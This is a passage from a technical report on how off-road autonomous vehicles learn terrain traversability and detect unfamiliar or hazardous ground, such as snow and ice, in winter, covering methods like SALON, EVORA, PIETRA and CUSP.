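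Alignment reduces the distance between the summer and winter feature distributions, which is one term in Ben-David and colleagues' bound, but it does not guarantee that safe winter ground ends up with the same features as safe summer ground. Suppose 90% of patches are safe in summer and 50% in winter. If alignment makes the two feature distributions identical, a classifier that makes no mistakes in summer will also label 90% of winter patches safe. At least 40% of all winter patches are then unsafe but labelled safe.

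Pairs of images of the same place, like those the Finnish researchers used to match drone images to maps, give the network better guidance. They suit localization because the place stays the same, but whether a vehicle can cross that place may change with the season.

Features from a foundation model can stay fairly similar across seasons without any alignment step, but in the OT-Drive tests a pretrained encoder alone did not close the performance gap on unfamiliar scenes.

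### How a vehicle learns while driving

A vehicle can also label the ground itself by driving over it, which researchers call self-supervised learning:

1. The camera records the ground ahead, and a foundation model converts each part of the image into features.
2. The vehicle crosses a patch and measures its vibration, or how far its speed fell short of the command.
3. The software uses odometry to find that patch in the earlier image and attaches the measurement to its features.
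4. A small model learns to predict the measurement from the features.
5. The software applies the model to everything in view and updates the cost map, so the planner also gets new ratings for similar ground that the vehicle has not yet reached.

Robots in DARPA's LAGR programme learned on site in the 2000s. Foundation models have since made this easier, because the small model trained on site no longer has to learn from scratch what grass looks like. *Fast Traversability Estimation for Wild Visual Navigation* (2023) introduced a system that uses this approach. It learned from minutes of human demonstration and navigated 1.4 km in natural surroundings.

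Mattamala, Frey and colleagues (2024), in *Wild Visual Navigation*, extended it and tested it on ANYmal robots. Their software calculates a speed error e, half the sum of the squared differences between commanded and actual speed in the forward and sideways directions. It converts this to a traversability score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(k(e − e₀)))

The e outside the exponent's brackets is the mathematical constant, and k and e₀ are settings for each robot. With illustrative values of 30 for k and 0.1 for e₀, a robot told to walk at 1 m/s scores the ground at 0.95 if it manages 0.9 m/s and at 0.08 if it manages only 0.4 m/s.

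The robot has no measurements for ground it has not crossed. The software provisionally scores this ground 0, but gives that score less weight in training the more the ground resembles something the robot has crossed. The model therefore learns to avoid a tree, which looks nothing like the path, while the 0 for an uncrossed patch of path has almost no effect because the patch resembles ground the robot has crossed.

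In an English wood, a person steered the robot through loose dirt and grass for two minutes. It then reached all eight goals by itself, including some behind trees. On three walks of 0.5 to 1.4 km along a park footpath, it mostly stayed on the path, although a person sometimes corrected its heading at junctions. For one walk, the team relaxed the settings that determine what counts as familiar, and the robot headed for muddy patches that looked like the path, so someone had to intervene.

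### SALON: learning within seconds

Sivaprakasam, Triest and colleagues (2024) objected in *SALON* that Wild Visual Navigation penalises uncrossed ground so heavily that a person has to drive over every type of terrain first. Their system starts with a single human label, made by clicking on a tree in an earlier image. The software permanently stores the tree's features with a high penalty, which it also applies to other trees because their features are similar.

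The software ran on a full-size all-terrain vehicle. When a tyre passes over a patch of ground, the software stores the patch's visual features, the vehicle's speed and the roughness of the ride. It calculates roughness from the strength of vibrations in chosen frequency bands, measured by accelerometers and a suspension sensor. To predict the roughness ahead, it gives most weight to stored samples with similar features and speeds, and adds a margin to the prediction where it has few such samples.

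The same samples set speed limits. The operator chooses the highest acceptable roughness, and the vehicle gradually speeds up as long as the ride stays well below that roughness.

In one example, the software at first rated all grass as harder to cross than it was. Less than ten seconds later, after a few seconds of driving on grass, it could distinguish short grass from rougher vegetation. On recordings from a wheelchair fitted with sensors, it took about five seconds to learn that cobblestones were rougher than the pavement.

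The team then drove five laps of a figure-eight course with each of several systems. The table shows how often the safety driver stepped in to prevent damage.

| System | Interventions on laps 1 to 5 | Total | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric rules | 3, 6, 5, 5, 4 | 23 | 4.7 m/s |
| Terrain labels with hand-set costs | 4, 6, 4, 4, 4 | 22 | 3.6 m/s |
| Roughness model trained beforehand | 3, 6, 3, 3, 4 | 19 | 4.0 m/s |
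| Velociraptor, trained on expert driving | 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 4.8 m/s |
| SALON, lower roughness limit | 2, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 3.6 m/s |
| SALON, higher roughness limit | 2, 0, 1, 0, 1 | 4 | 4.4 m/s |

Across both settings, SALON needed four interventions on its two first laps and three on its eight later laps. If every lap had carried the same risk, four or more of the seven interventions would have occurred on the first laps only about 3% of the time. None of the systems that could not learn during the drive improved similarly, which supports learning as the explanation. But the later laps repeated the same course, so they measure how SALON drives on ground much like what it has just crossed, not how it drives when it first encounters new terrain.

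Sivaprakasam and colleagues say that SALON beat the other systems on everything except speed. But at its higher roughness limit, SALON needed as many interventions as Velociraptor. Its advantage was clearer in choosing routes. SALON made two poor choices in five laps at each roughness limit, while Velociraptor made eight.

The method also required preparation beyond the few seconds of driving and one click. The team first recorded a small set of drives in which a passenger rated the ride, and tuned the roughness formula to match the ratings. A unit with a different vehicle would probably have to repeat this tuning. The visual features came from a foundation model, and the team compressed them using images from another off-road area. None of the tests took place in snow, where low vibration can be misleading because deep snow may give a smooth ride until the vehicle sinks.

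### Adapting the motion model to ice, mud and snow

For ground where the danger is slipping or sinking, a vehicle can learn how much of each command turns into motion. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning for Traversability Prediction with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptation*, use two traction factors:

actual forward speed = a · commanded forward speed

actual turning rate = b · commanded turning rate

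Without slip, both factors are 1. They need separate values because a skid-steered vehicle on ice may roll forward well but barely turn. In mud or deep snow, resistance can also reduce a, even if the vehicle points the right way.

The software estimates the factors by comparing the motion it predicted with the motion that odometry measured, then moves its estimate part of the way towards the new value. For example, a vehicle might move from gravel, where a is 0.93, to snow, where a is 0.6. If the software closes a fifth of the remaining gap at each update and updates ten times a second, its estimate reaches about 0.64 after one second. Larger corrections would make the estimate adapt faster but also make it more sensitive to measurement noise. The odometry cannot rely on wheel measurements alone, because they would not reveal the slip.

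Even if the vehicle estimates the factors within a second, at 5 m/s it is already 5 m onto the ice by then. Lee and colleagues therefore train a network to predict the factors from the vehicle's speed and the appearance and shape of the ground under each wheel, so that the planner can slow the vehicle before it reaches the ice. But such a network might not distinguish the November snow at Montmorency from the April snow, so the vehicle would still need to correct the prediction once its wheels began to slip.

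### A motion model tested across four seasons

In *Structured Perception Representations for Off-road Dynamics Learning*, Nye, Triest and colleagues (2026) measured how well a motion model trained without snow works on snow. They recorded 16.3 hours of driving with an all-terrain vehicle at two sites in all four seasons. They trained the model on 2.2 hours from one site in spring, summer and autumn, and tested it on 2.1 hours from both sites. Winter drives, with thick ice and snow 15 to 23 cm deep, made up 34% of the test data.

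The model receives the last five seconds of motion and commands, the planned commands, and an overhead map of the ground's shape and visual features. It predicts the next five seconds of motion in 0.1-second steps. At each step, it uses the map features at the predicted tyre positions to correct the prediction. The table gives the mean squared error in position, in square metres.

| Model | All test drives | Snow-covered ground |
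|---|---|---|
| Hand-derived motion model | 2.10 | 2.68 |
| Network without terrain data | 1.99 | 2.54 |
| Network with one camera image | 1.77 | 2.34 |
| Network that reads the whole map once | 1.46 | 2.10 |
| Network that looks up the ground under the tyres | 1.21 | 1.74 |

The best network's error on snow was 17% lower than that of the next best. Its error was still much higher on snow, at 1.74, than on the remaining drives, where it was about 0.94 if the snow drives are the same 34% of the data. The same calculation for the other models gives a gap of 0.8 to 1.0 between snow and other ground. Terrain data therefore improved the predictions in every season but hardly narrowed the winter gap. All the winter drives went into the test set, so the study does not show whether training on some of them would narrow it.

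The results in the last two rows depend on another network that fills in parts of the map the lidar has not covered. Without it, the best model's error on snow rose to 2.45, worse than with a single camera image. The team could not run the map-based models with filled-in maps in its driving trials.

Those trials were on gravel, dirt and steep slopes. On the steeper course, the vehicle's largest deviation from its path was 2.74 m with the new model, 3.67 m with the whole-map network and 3.35 m with the network that had no terrain data. But the new model's average deviation was larger, at 0.60 m compared with 0.43 and 0.45 m for the other two. Better predictions did not always produce better driving, partly because the planner's settings also affect the path.

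The model does not change during a drive. Nye and colleagues suggest that online adaptation could make it more robust.

### New learning can erase old

A network that learns while driving uses the same internal weights for every terrain. Adjusting them to fit sand can change how it rates grass, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. A supply vehicle that adapts to snow in December might have to relearn bare ground in May.

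Hindel, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Online Robot-Agnostic Traversability Estimation for Open-World Environments*, measured forgetting on 11 terrains. They recorded about 50,000 images over four months with a four-legged robot and a wheeled one. The network learned one terrain after another, and the team compared its traversability ratings with hand-labelled maps using a version of intersection over union (IoU). In one test area, the four-legged robot's network scored only 10.1% without protection against forgetting.

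Their remedy is replay, which mixes stored examples from earlier terrain into training on new terrain. Replay raised the score to 37.2%, and to 39.4% when the team also inserted stored features into unlabelled parts of new images. A network trained on all the terrains together scored 42.1%, so replay recovered most of the performance lost by training on one terrain after another.

The memory can be small because it stores features instead of whole images, but the score depends on how many features it stores and how often training replays them. The score was 39.4% with 200 stored features, 31.4% with 20 and 32.2% with 2,000. Hindel and colleagues think that too many old features make it harder for the network to learn new terrain. Replaying the memory at every tenth training step instead of every step cut the score to 18.4%.

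Other researchers choose or create old examples differently. When SALON's memory is full, it discards a sample from the most common combination of terrain and speed instead of the oldest sample. This made the stored samples more varied, but the team did not measure whether the vehicle forgot less. Lee and colleagues store no old data and instead use a second network to generate artificial examples of earlier terrain, keeping only those the software rates as trustworthy. They report that this reduced forgetting in driving tests. When Hindel and colleagues built the method into their own system, its scores fluctuated strongly as a new type of grass appeared.

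Stored examples can also mislead a vehicle when terrain that looks the same behaves differently. A vehicle relying on examples of firm November snow would treat loose April snow as firm. Hindel and colleagues tested a comparable conflict in a forest where low branches barely slowed a wheeled robot but trapped the legs of a walking one. They swapped the two robots' networks and continued training them. The terrain ratings changed to suit the new robot because the software regularly recalculates the values attached to its stored features. This adjustment is gradual, however, so it may lag behind a thaw that softens snow within a day.

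### Ground the vehicle never crosses

Labels collected by driving cover only ground that the vehicle has crossed, which makes overly cautious ratings much harder to correct than overly optimistic ones. If the software rates a firm snowfield as dangerous, the planner avoids it, and the vehicle never collects the measurements that would correct the rating. It does collect them when it drives into a snow-filled ditch that the software rated as safe.

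A person can extend the labels by demonstrating a crossing, as in Wild Visual Navigation, or the vehicle can extend them by approaching a limit gradually, as SALON does with speed. Another robot's experience can also help, but only if that robot moves similarly, as the branches in the forest showed. SALON also treats ground unlike anything in its reference images as impassable, which is safer but can rule out usable routes.

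None of these methods works well for thin ice. A vehicle cannot safely collect examples of breaking through, and caution about unfamiliar ground does not help if thin ice looks like thick ice it has already crossed. SALON's single click works for trees because they look alike and are all dangerous, but a click on thin ice would also make the vehicle treat every safe frozen lake as more dangerous.

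A smaller accident of this kind happened during one of Nye and colleagues' test drives. Ice broke under the vehicle's weight, and the tyres lodged in the resulting rut. Every model predicted that the vehicle would travel farther than it did. The maps recorded the surface before it broke and contained no measurement of its strength.

Nye and colleagues propose combining real recordings with simulation, which can supply as many examples of a vehicle breaking through ice as training requires. But these examples would help only if the real vehicle's sensors could measure a difference between thin and thick ice. Until they can, a person has to check the ice before the vehicle drives onto the lake.

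## Experiments with recognising unfamiliar terrain and acting cautiously

A vehicle that cannot safely learn about new ground could still recognise that the ground is new, then slow down, go around it or ask for help. Its terrain classifier attaches a confidence to every label, but that confidence can be close to 100% on ground unlike anything in the training data, so the vehicle cannot rely on it to recognise new ground.

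### Why confidence stays high on unfamiliar ground

A classifier calculates a score z for each class and converts the scores into confidences that add up to 1:

confidence in class k = e^(z_k) / Σ e^(z_j)

where the sum runs over all the classes. If the only classes are "safe" and "unsafe", a lead of 2 points for "safe" gives a confidence of 88%. The formula compares the classes only with each other, so a snowdrift that fits neither class well still gets 88% if "safe" leads by 2 points.

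Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, showed that ReLU networks, a very common type, are almost always highly confident far from their training data. A ReLU network divides all possible inputs into regions and applies one linear formula in each. Far enough out in any direction, a single formula applies, and one class's lead usually grows in proportion to the distance. For example, moving five times as far out increases a lead of 2 points to 10 and raises the confidence to 99.995%.

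Pixel values have a limited range, so images cannot be infinitely far from the training data. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that a network's confidence on images therefore cannot come arbitrarily close to 100%, but it can still be misleadingly high. Hein and colleagues trained networks to give low confidence on inputs far from the training data without raising their error on ordinary test images. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) instead adds a class that scores higher than the others on such inputs. Neither method guarantees low confidence on a snowy track, which may look similar to pale gravel in the training images.

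### Noisy data and missing data

A prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from differences that the sensors cannot measure. For example, two bushes may look identical even though one bends and the other stops the vehicle, and recording more bushes will not change that. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of training data and shrinks as engineers collect more. The firm November snow and loose April snow at Montmorency would cause epistemic uncertainty in a network trained on neither. If the network were trained on both, the remaining uncertainty would be aleatoric.

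Engineers can estimate epistemic uncertainty with an ensemble, which is several copies of a network trained from different random starting points. The copies' predictions tend to be similar where training data was plentiful and to differ elsewhere. If five copies all give a patch a 50% chance of being safe, similar patches in the training data probably had mixed outcomes. If they give it 10%, 10%, 50%, 90% and 90%, the average is still 50%, but the disagreement suggests missing data. Agreement is weaker evidence that the data was sufficient, because copies trained on the same images can make the same mistake.

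Durasov, Bagautdinov and colleagues, in *Masksembles for Uncertainty Estimation*, describe ensembles as one of the best methods for estimating uncertainty, but one that takes a great deal of computation to train and run. Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network repeatedly with random parts switched off, needs less computation but is less reliable. Their own method, Masksembles, falls between the two in both computation and reliability.

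In *Uncertainty-aware Perception Models for Off-road Autonomous Unmanned Ground Vehicles*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2022) extended Masksembles to terrain labelling, an early application to military-type UGVs. They combined several off-road datasets because they expected a model trained on one to transfer poorly to new places. Training the model to capture uncertainty also made its labels considerably more accurate. After testing it on recordings from a UGV in a new environment, they concluded that it could run on the vehicle during a drive.

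Better uncertainty estimates help a vehicle avoid danger only if they affect how it drives. *Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) observes that engineers use such estimates mainly as a diagnostic and rarely build them into planning or control.

### How EVORA avoids unfamiliar ground

*EVORA* (Cai, Ancha and colleagues, 2023) connects the two kinds of uncertainty to a planner. It uses a network trained to predict traction, the ratio of achieved to commanded speed, separately for driving forward and turning. The network takes the height and terrain label of each patch of ground and assigns a probability to each of several ranges of traction. For a bush, it might predict a 60% chance of traction near 0.9 and a 40% chance of traction near 0.1, neither of which is close to the average of 0.58.

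To collect training data, a person drove a wheeled robot for ten minutes or a four-legged one for five, while the software recorded the traction in each map cell the robot crossed.

To flag unfamiliar ground, a second network estimates how densely the training examples cover the area around a new patch's features. The software converts this density into a score:

g = (density − lowest training density) / (highest training density − lowest training density)

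A score below 0 means the patch is less typical than anything in the training set. Engineers can raise the threshold above 0 to make the robot more cautious.

EVORA's network is evidential, meaning that it also estimates how much training evidence supports each prediction. The evidence n is proportional to the density. The final prediction is a weighted average:

prediction = (n₀ × fallback + n × learned prediction) / (n₀ + n)

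Here n₀ is a small fixed weight, and the fallback treats every traction value as equally likely. This method requires one pass through a single network, compared with five passes for an ensemble of five networks.

On synthetic terrain, the software's flagging of unfamiliar patches scored 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Given a random familiar patch and a random unfamiliar one, it would pick the wrong one as unfamiliar about one time in six.

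The planner handles unpredictable traction by assuming a bad outcome. An operator sets a risk tolerance α, and the planner uses the average traction over the worst α share of outcomes, a measure called conditional value at risk. For the bush, traction averages 0.1 over the worst 40% of outcomes and 0.5 over the worst 80%. If the robot is commanded to drive at 1 m/s, the planner therefore predicts a speed of 0.1 m/s with α at 0.4, and 0.5 m/s with α at 0.8. It simulates hundreds of command sequences at these reduced speeds and picks the one with the earliest predicted arrival, after adding a penalty for crossing ground flagged as unfamiliar.

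Too much caution can leave the robot stuck, because the paths its planner simulates become too short to find a way around obstacles. In simulations with 70% vegetation, a simpler planner that always avoided vegetation had the highest success rate. EVORA's planner could reach the goal faster, but it succeeded less often.

Cai and colleagues tested avoiding unfamiliar ground in a simulation built from recordings of two forests, one used for training and the other for testing. Raising the threshold improved the success rate by up to 30%, and at a threshold of 0.75 nearly every run succeeded, though the runs took longer. They chose the two routes to highlight the most difficult ground.

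Outdoors, the four-legged robot made six trips through vegetation much taller than any in its training data. It needed no help when it avoided unfamiliar ground, but without this precaution it got stuck and people had to steer it out. Six trips without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 39%, at 95% confidence. In indoor tests, a small car completed all five of its two-lap races with the risk setting α at 0.8.

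EVORA may not detect that snow is unfamiliar, because it checks terrain labels and heights instead of the image itself. If its classifier, trained without snow, labels a smooth snowfield as gravel, the density network receives data describing flat gravel, which is familiar. Cai and colleagues warn that the system may fail when lighting or season makes a place look too different from the training sites. *Evidential Semantic Mapping in Off-road Environments with Uncertainty-aware Bayesian Kernel Inference* (2024) addresses the problem earlier, by accounting for the labels' uncertainty when building the map.

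### How PIETRA fills the gap with physics

In a northern winter, avoiding all unfamiliar ground could leave a vehicle with no route. Cai, Queeney and colleagues (2024), in *PIETRA*, therefore replaced EVORA's fallback with simple physical rules. Their network also predicts how far the vehicle will roll sideways and pitch forwards or backwards. The rules are:

traction on hard ground = 1 − slope / maximum slope

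traction in vegetation = 1 − plant height / maximum height

tilt = arctan(height difference between two wheels / distance between them)

The software limits traction to values between 0 and 1. For a small test car, the maximum plant height is set to 20 cm, which gives a traction of 0.75 in plants 5 cm tall and 0.25 in plants 15 cm tall.

The weighted average gives the physical rules more influence on unfamiliar ground. Suppose the learned prediction is 0.9, the physical one is 0.4, and n₀ is 12. On familiar ground, where n is 1,200, the result is 0.895, almost the learned value. On unfamiliar ground, where n is 3, it is 0.5. PIETRA also penalises the network during training for straying too far from the rules.

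In simulation, Cai and colleagues trained the models on fairly even rocky ground and tested them on rougher ground. They then drove the small car around an indoor arena with a ramp and artificial bushes. The car had trained for ten minutes on flat floor and turf, so the ramp and tall bushes were new to it. The table gives prediction errors from the simulation and failures from the arena.

| System | Error on familiar ground | Error on unfamiliar ground | Failures in 20 real runs |
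|---|---|---|---|
| PIETRA | 2.68 | 2.78 | 1 |
| EVORA | 2.72 | 3.35 | 3 |
| Physical rules alone | 2.93 | 3.10 | 4 |

PIETRA also had the highest success rate in simulated driving. In the arena, EVORA went out of bounds three times because it took wide detours around unfamiliar ground. The physical rules overestimated the grip of the concrete floor, which the learned model had measured.

The difference in real failures could be due to chance. If PIETRA and EVORA were equally reliable, four failures would split at least this strongly in PIETRA's favour about 30% of the time. The trial also left out localization errors, because an external camera system supplied the car's position.

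The physical fallback works only if its rules hold on the new ground. PIETRA's rule for hard ground would give deep, level snow a traction of 1, because the slope is zero. The car also identified vegetation by green pixels, so it would have treated a snow-covered bush as hard ground. A winter version would need a rule based on snow depth and strength, and a way to measure both.

### What no detector can guarantee

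In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked whether any learning method could reliably detect unfamiliar inputs. They considered a classifier that trains only on known classes, then must label inputs from those classes correctly and flag all others. They defined the task as learnable if one method approaches the best possible result as training data grow, for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar distributions in a given set.

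Detecting unfamiliar inputs is provably not learnable if the set of possible distributions includes every distribution. One obstacle is overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. If a white surface can be either a familiar road or an unfamiliar snow-filled ditch, no detector can flag the ditch without also flagging the road. Some impossibility results hold even without overlap, since a detector cannot learn from the training data where the unfamiliar inputs will lie.

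In an extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) show that detection is still learnable under narrower conditions. For a standard family of neural networks, when familiar and unfamiliar data do not overlap, it is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that condition, but even a black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has more than 10³⁰ possible versions, and the theorem does not guarantee that a practical amount of data will be enough.

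The theory supports detection when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style. A detector trained on summer forest therefore has a better chance of flagging a whiteout than of separating two kinds of snow. Fang and colleagues conclude that engineers need different detectors for different situations. Their theory covers only new classes. A familiar track under snow is still a track, so it falls outside their definition even if the classifier gets it wrong.

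### CUSP: an alarm based on human judgment

In *CUSP*, Kang and Seo (2026) trained an alarm to detect danger instead of novelty, because unfamiliar ground can be safe and a vehicle can start to slide on familiar ground. Field recordings contain few actual failures because people usually take over first, often after the situation has been getting worse for several seconds. Three annotators therefore watched each recording and marked the earliest moment when continuing would lead into the hazard.

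The alarm works in two steps. Twice a second, a network looks at the camera image, especially the strip of ground along the planned path, together with the robot's speed and how sharply the path bends. It estimates the risk that such a moment will occur within the next four seconds. The software compares this risk with its normal level at the site to get a standardised score z, then adds up the evidence:

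C_new = max(0, C_old + z − 3)

The alarm sounds when C reaches a threshold. With an illustrative threshold of 10, a single frame with z = 8 raises C from 0 to 5, and C falls back to 0 within two frames if z returns to 0. A steady z of 5.5 adds 2.5 per frame and triggers the alarm on the fourth. A brief glare is therefore less likely to trigger the alarm than a slope that keeps getting steeper.

Kang and Seo trained the network on 163 takeovers and 329 minutes of normal driving at six sites, then tested it on 142 takeovers and 205 minutes of normal driving at five others. The alarm caught 85 of the 142 takeovers (60%), while the best two of nine adapted alternatives caught 26 each. Wild Visual Navigation was one of those two, and SALON caught 24, although neither Wild Visual Navigation nor SALON was designed as an alarm.

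For 64 events, the alarm came more than two seconds before the person took over. It was still late, a median of 3.7 seconds after the moment the annotators had marked. At 5 m/s, a vehicle that can brake at only 2 m/s² on snow takes 2.5 seconds to stop, so a two-second warning might not be enough. However, people took over before the failure, which leaves some extra time.

The target was ten false alarms per hour, and the actual rate ranged from 7.3 to 12.9 across sites. The software set its threshold from the first two minutes of normal driving at each site. If a supply vehicle starts on packed snow and later reaches loose snow, that threshold could be out of date.

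At three of the test sites a person drove, and the software used the route the driver later followed as the planned path. That information would not be available to a working alarm in advance. At the two autonomous sites, CUSP caught 44 of 61 events, compared with 20 for the best alternative, so its lead does not depend on having the driver's future route. The reported hazards include bushes, trunks, banks and sideways slopes, but not snow. Kang and Seo add that a low camera cannot see a ditch behind a crest until the robot is on it.

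### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose an alarm catches 95% of dangerous segments of a route and also sounds on 5% of safe ones. If 1% of segments are dangerous, 10,000 segments include 100 dangerous ones and 9,900 safe ones. The alarm sounds on 95 of the dangerous segments and 495 of the safe ones, so it is right

95 / (95 + 495) = 16%

of the time. The same alarm on a route where 20% of segments are dangerous would be right 83% of the time. To be right half the time on the first route, it could sound on no more than about 1% of safe segments.

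CUSP's results depend on the route in the same way. At the test sites, the alarm detected 85 events and gave about 32 false alarms, so roughly 73% of its alarms were correct. But those sites had about 40 events per hour of normal driving. On a route with one event per hour, the same alarm would detect 0.6 events and give about nine false alarms per hour, so only about 6% of its alarms would be correct.

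How much a false alarm matters depends on how the vehicle responds. If each segment in the first example is 10 m long, a 5 km supply run produces about 30 alarms, 25 of them false. Waiting two minutes for an operator at each alarm adds an hour to the run, whereas slowing from 1.5 to 0.75 m/s until the end of the segment adds about three minutes in total.

### What the vehicle can do after an alarm

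CUSP only issues a warning and leaves the response to a person or the navigation software. Kang and Seo suggest that a vehicle could learn how to respond from what people did in the same recordings. Each of the main responses works in some situations and fails in others.

| Response | When it helps | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Speed makes the hazard worse, or the sensors need more time | The vehicle needs momentum to cross soft snow |
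| Drive back along its tracks | The ground behind has just carried the vehicle | The vehicle has slid down a bank or cracked the ice behind it |
| Switch sensors | Low sun blinds the camera but not the lidar | A blizzard hides the surroundings from both |
| Continue on odometry | The vehicle loses its position only briefly | The route is narrow or the wheels slip |
| Ask an operator | The vehicle can wait safely and has a radio link | The link is down, or the video does not show the hazard |

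A robot can rely on odometry for only a short distance on a narrow route. Drift averaged 3.6% at Montmorency. At that rate, a robot with 1.5 m to spare on each side of a ski trail could use up that margin after about 42 m if all the drift were sideways. On the wider forest road, with 3.8 m to spare, it could go about 106 m.

The right response also depends on the cause of the problem, which an alarm may not identify. EVORA distinguishes unfamiliar ground from ground with unpredictable traction, but it does not check whether the vehicle's position estimate is correct. In the 2021 trials, the robot that headed for the trees had lost its position on a footpath it had already driven, where a terrain detector might have found nothing unfamiliar.

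### When the vehicle cannot stop and wait

Stopping is usually the safest choice for a slow UGV on firm ground, but it can be dangerous in other situations. Lake ice may not hold a parked vehicle even if it can carry a moving one. Hard braking on a slippery slope can make a vehicle slide. Near the front line, a stationary vehicle may be easier to hit, and if it is carrying a wounded soldier, the delay can be fatal.

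A drone uses its battery even while hovering, and it may have nowhere to land. If cold has cut its flight time to five minutes, waiting one minute for an answer uses a fifth of that time.

A vehicle that calls an operator for help depends on the same vulnerable radio link as remote driving. Even a working link may be too slow, since sending one 100-kilobyte image at 10 kilobits per second takes 80 seconds. The operator may then see only a white surface and be no better able than the vehicle to judge the snow's strength.

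The vehicle therefore needs a default action in case no answer arrives in time. Engineers can choose this action for each part of the route before departure. On a forest trail, the vehicle might stop and wait, while on a frozen lake it might return to shore along its own tracks.
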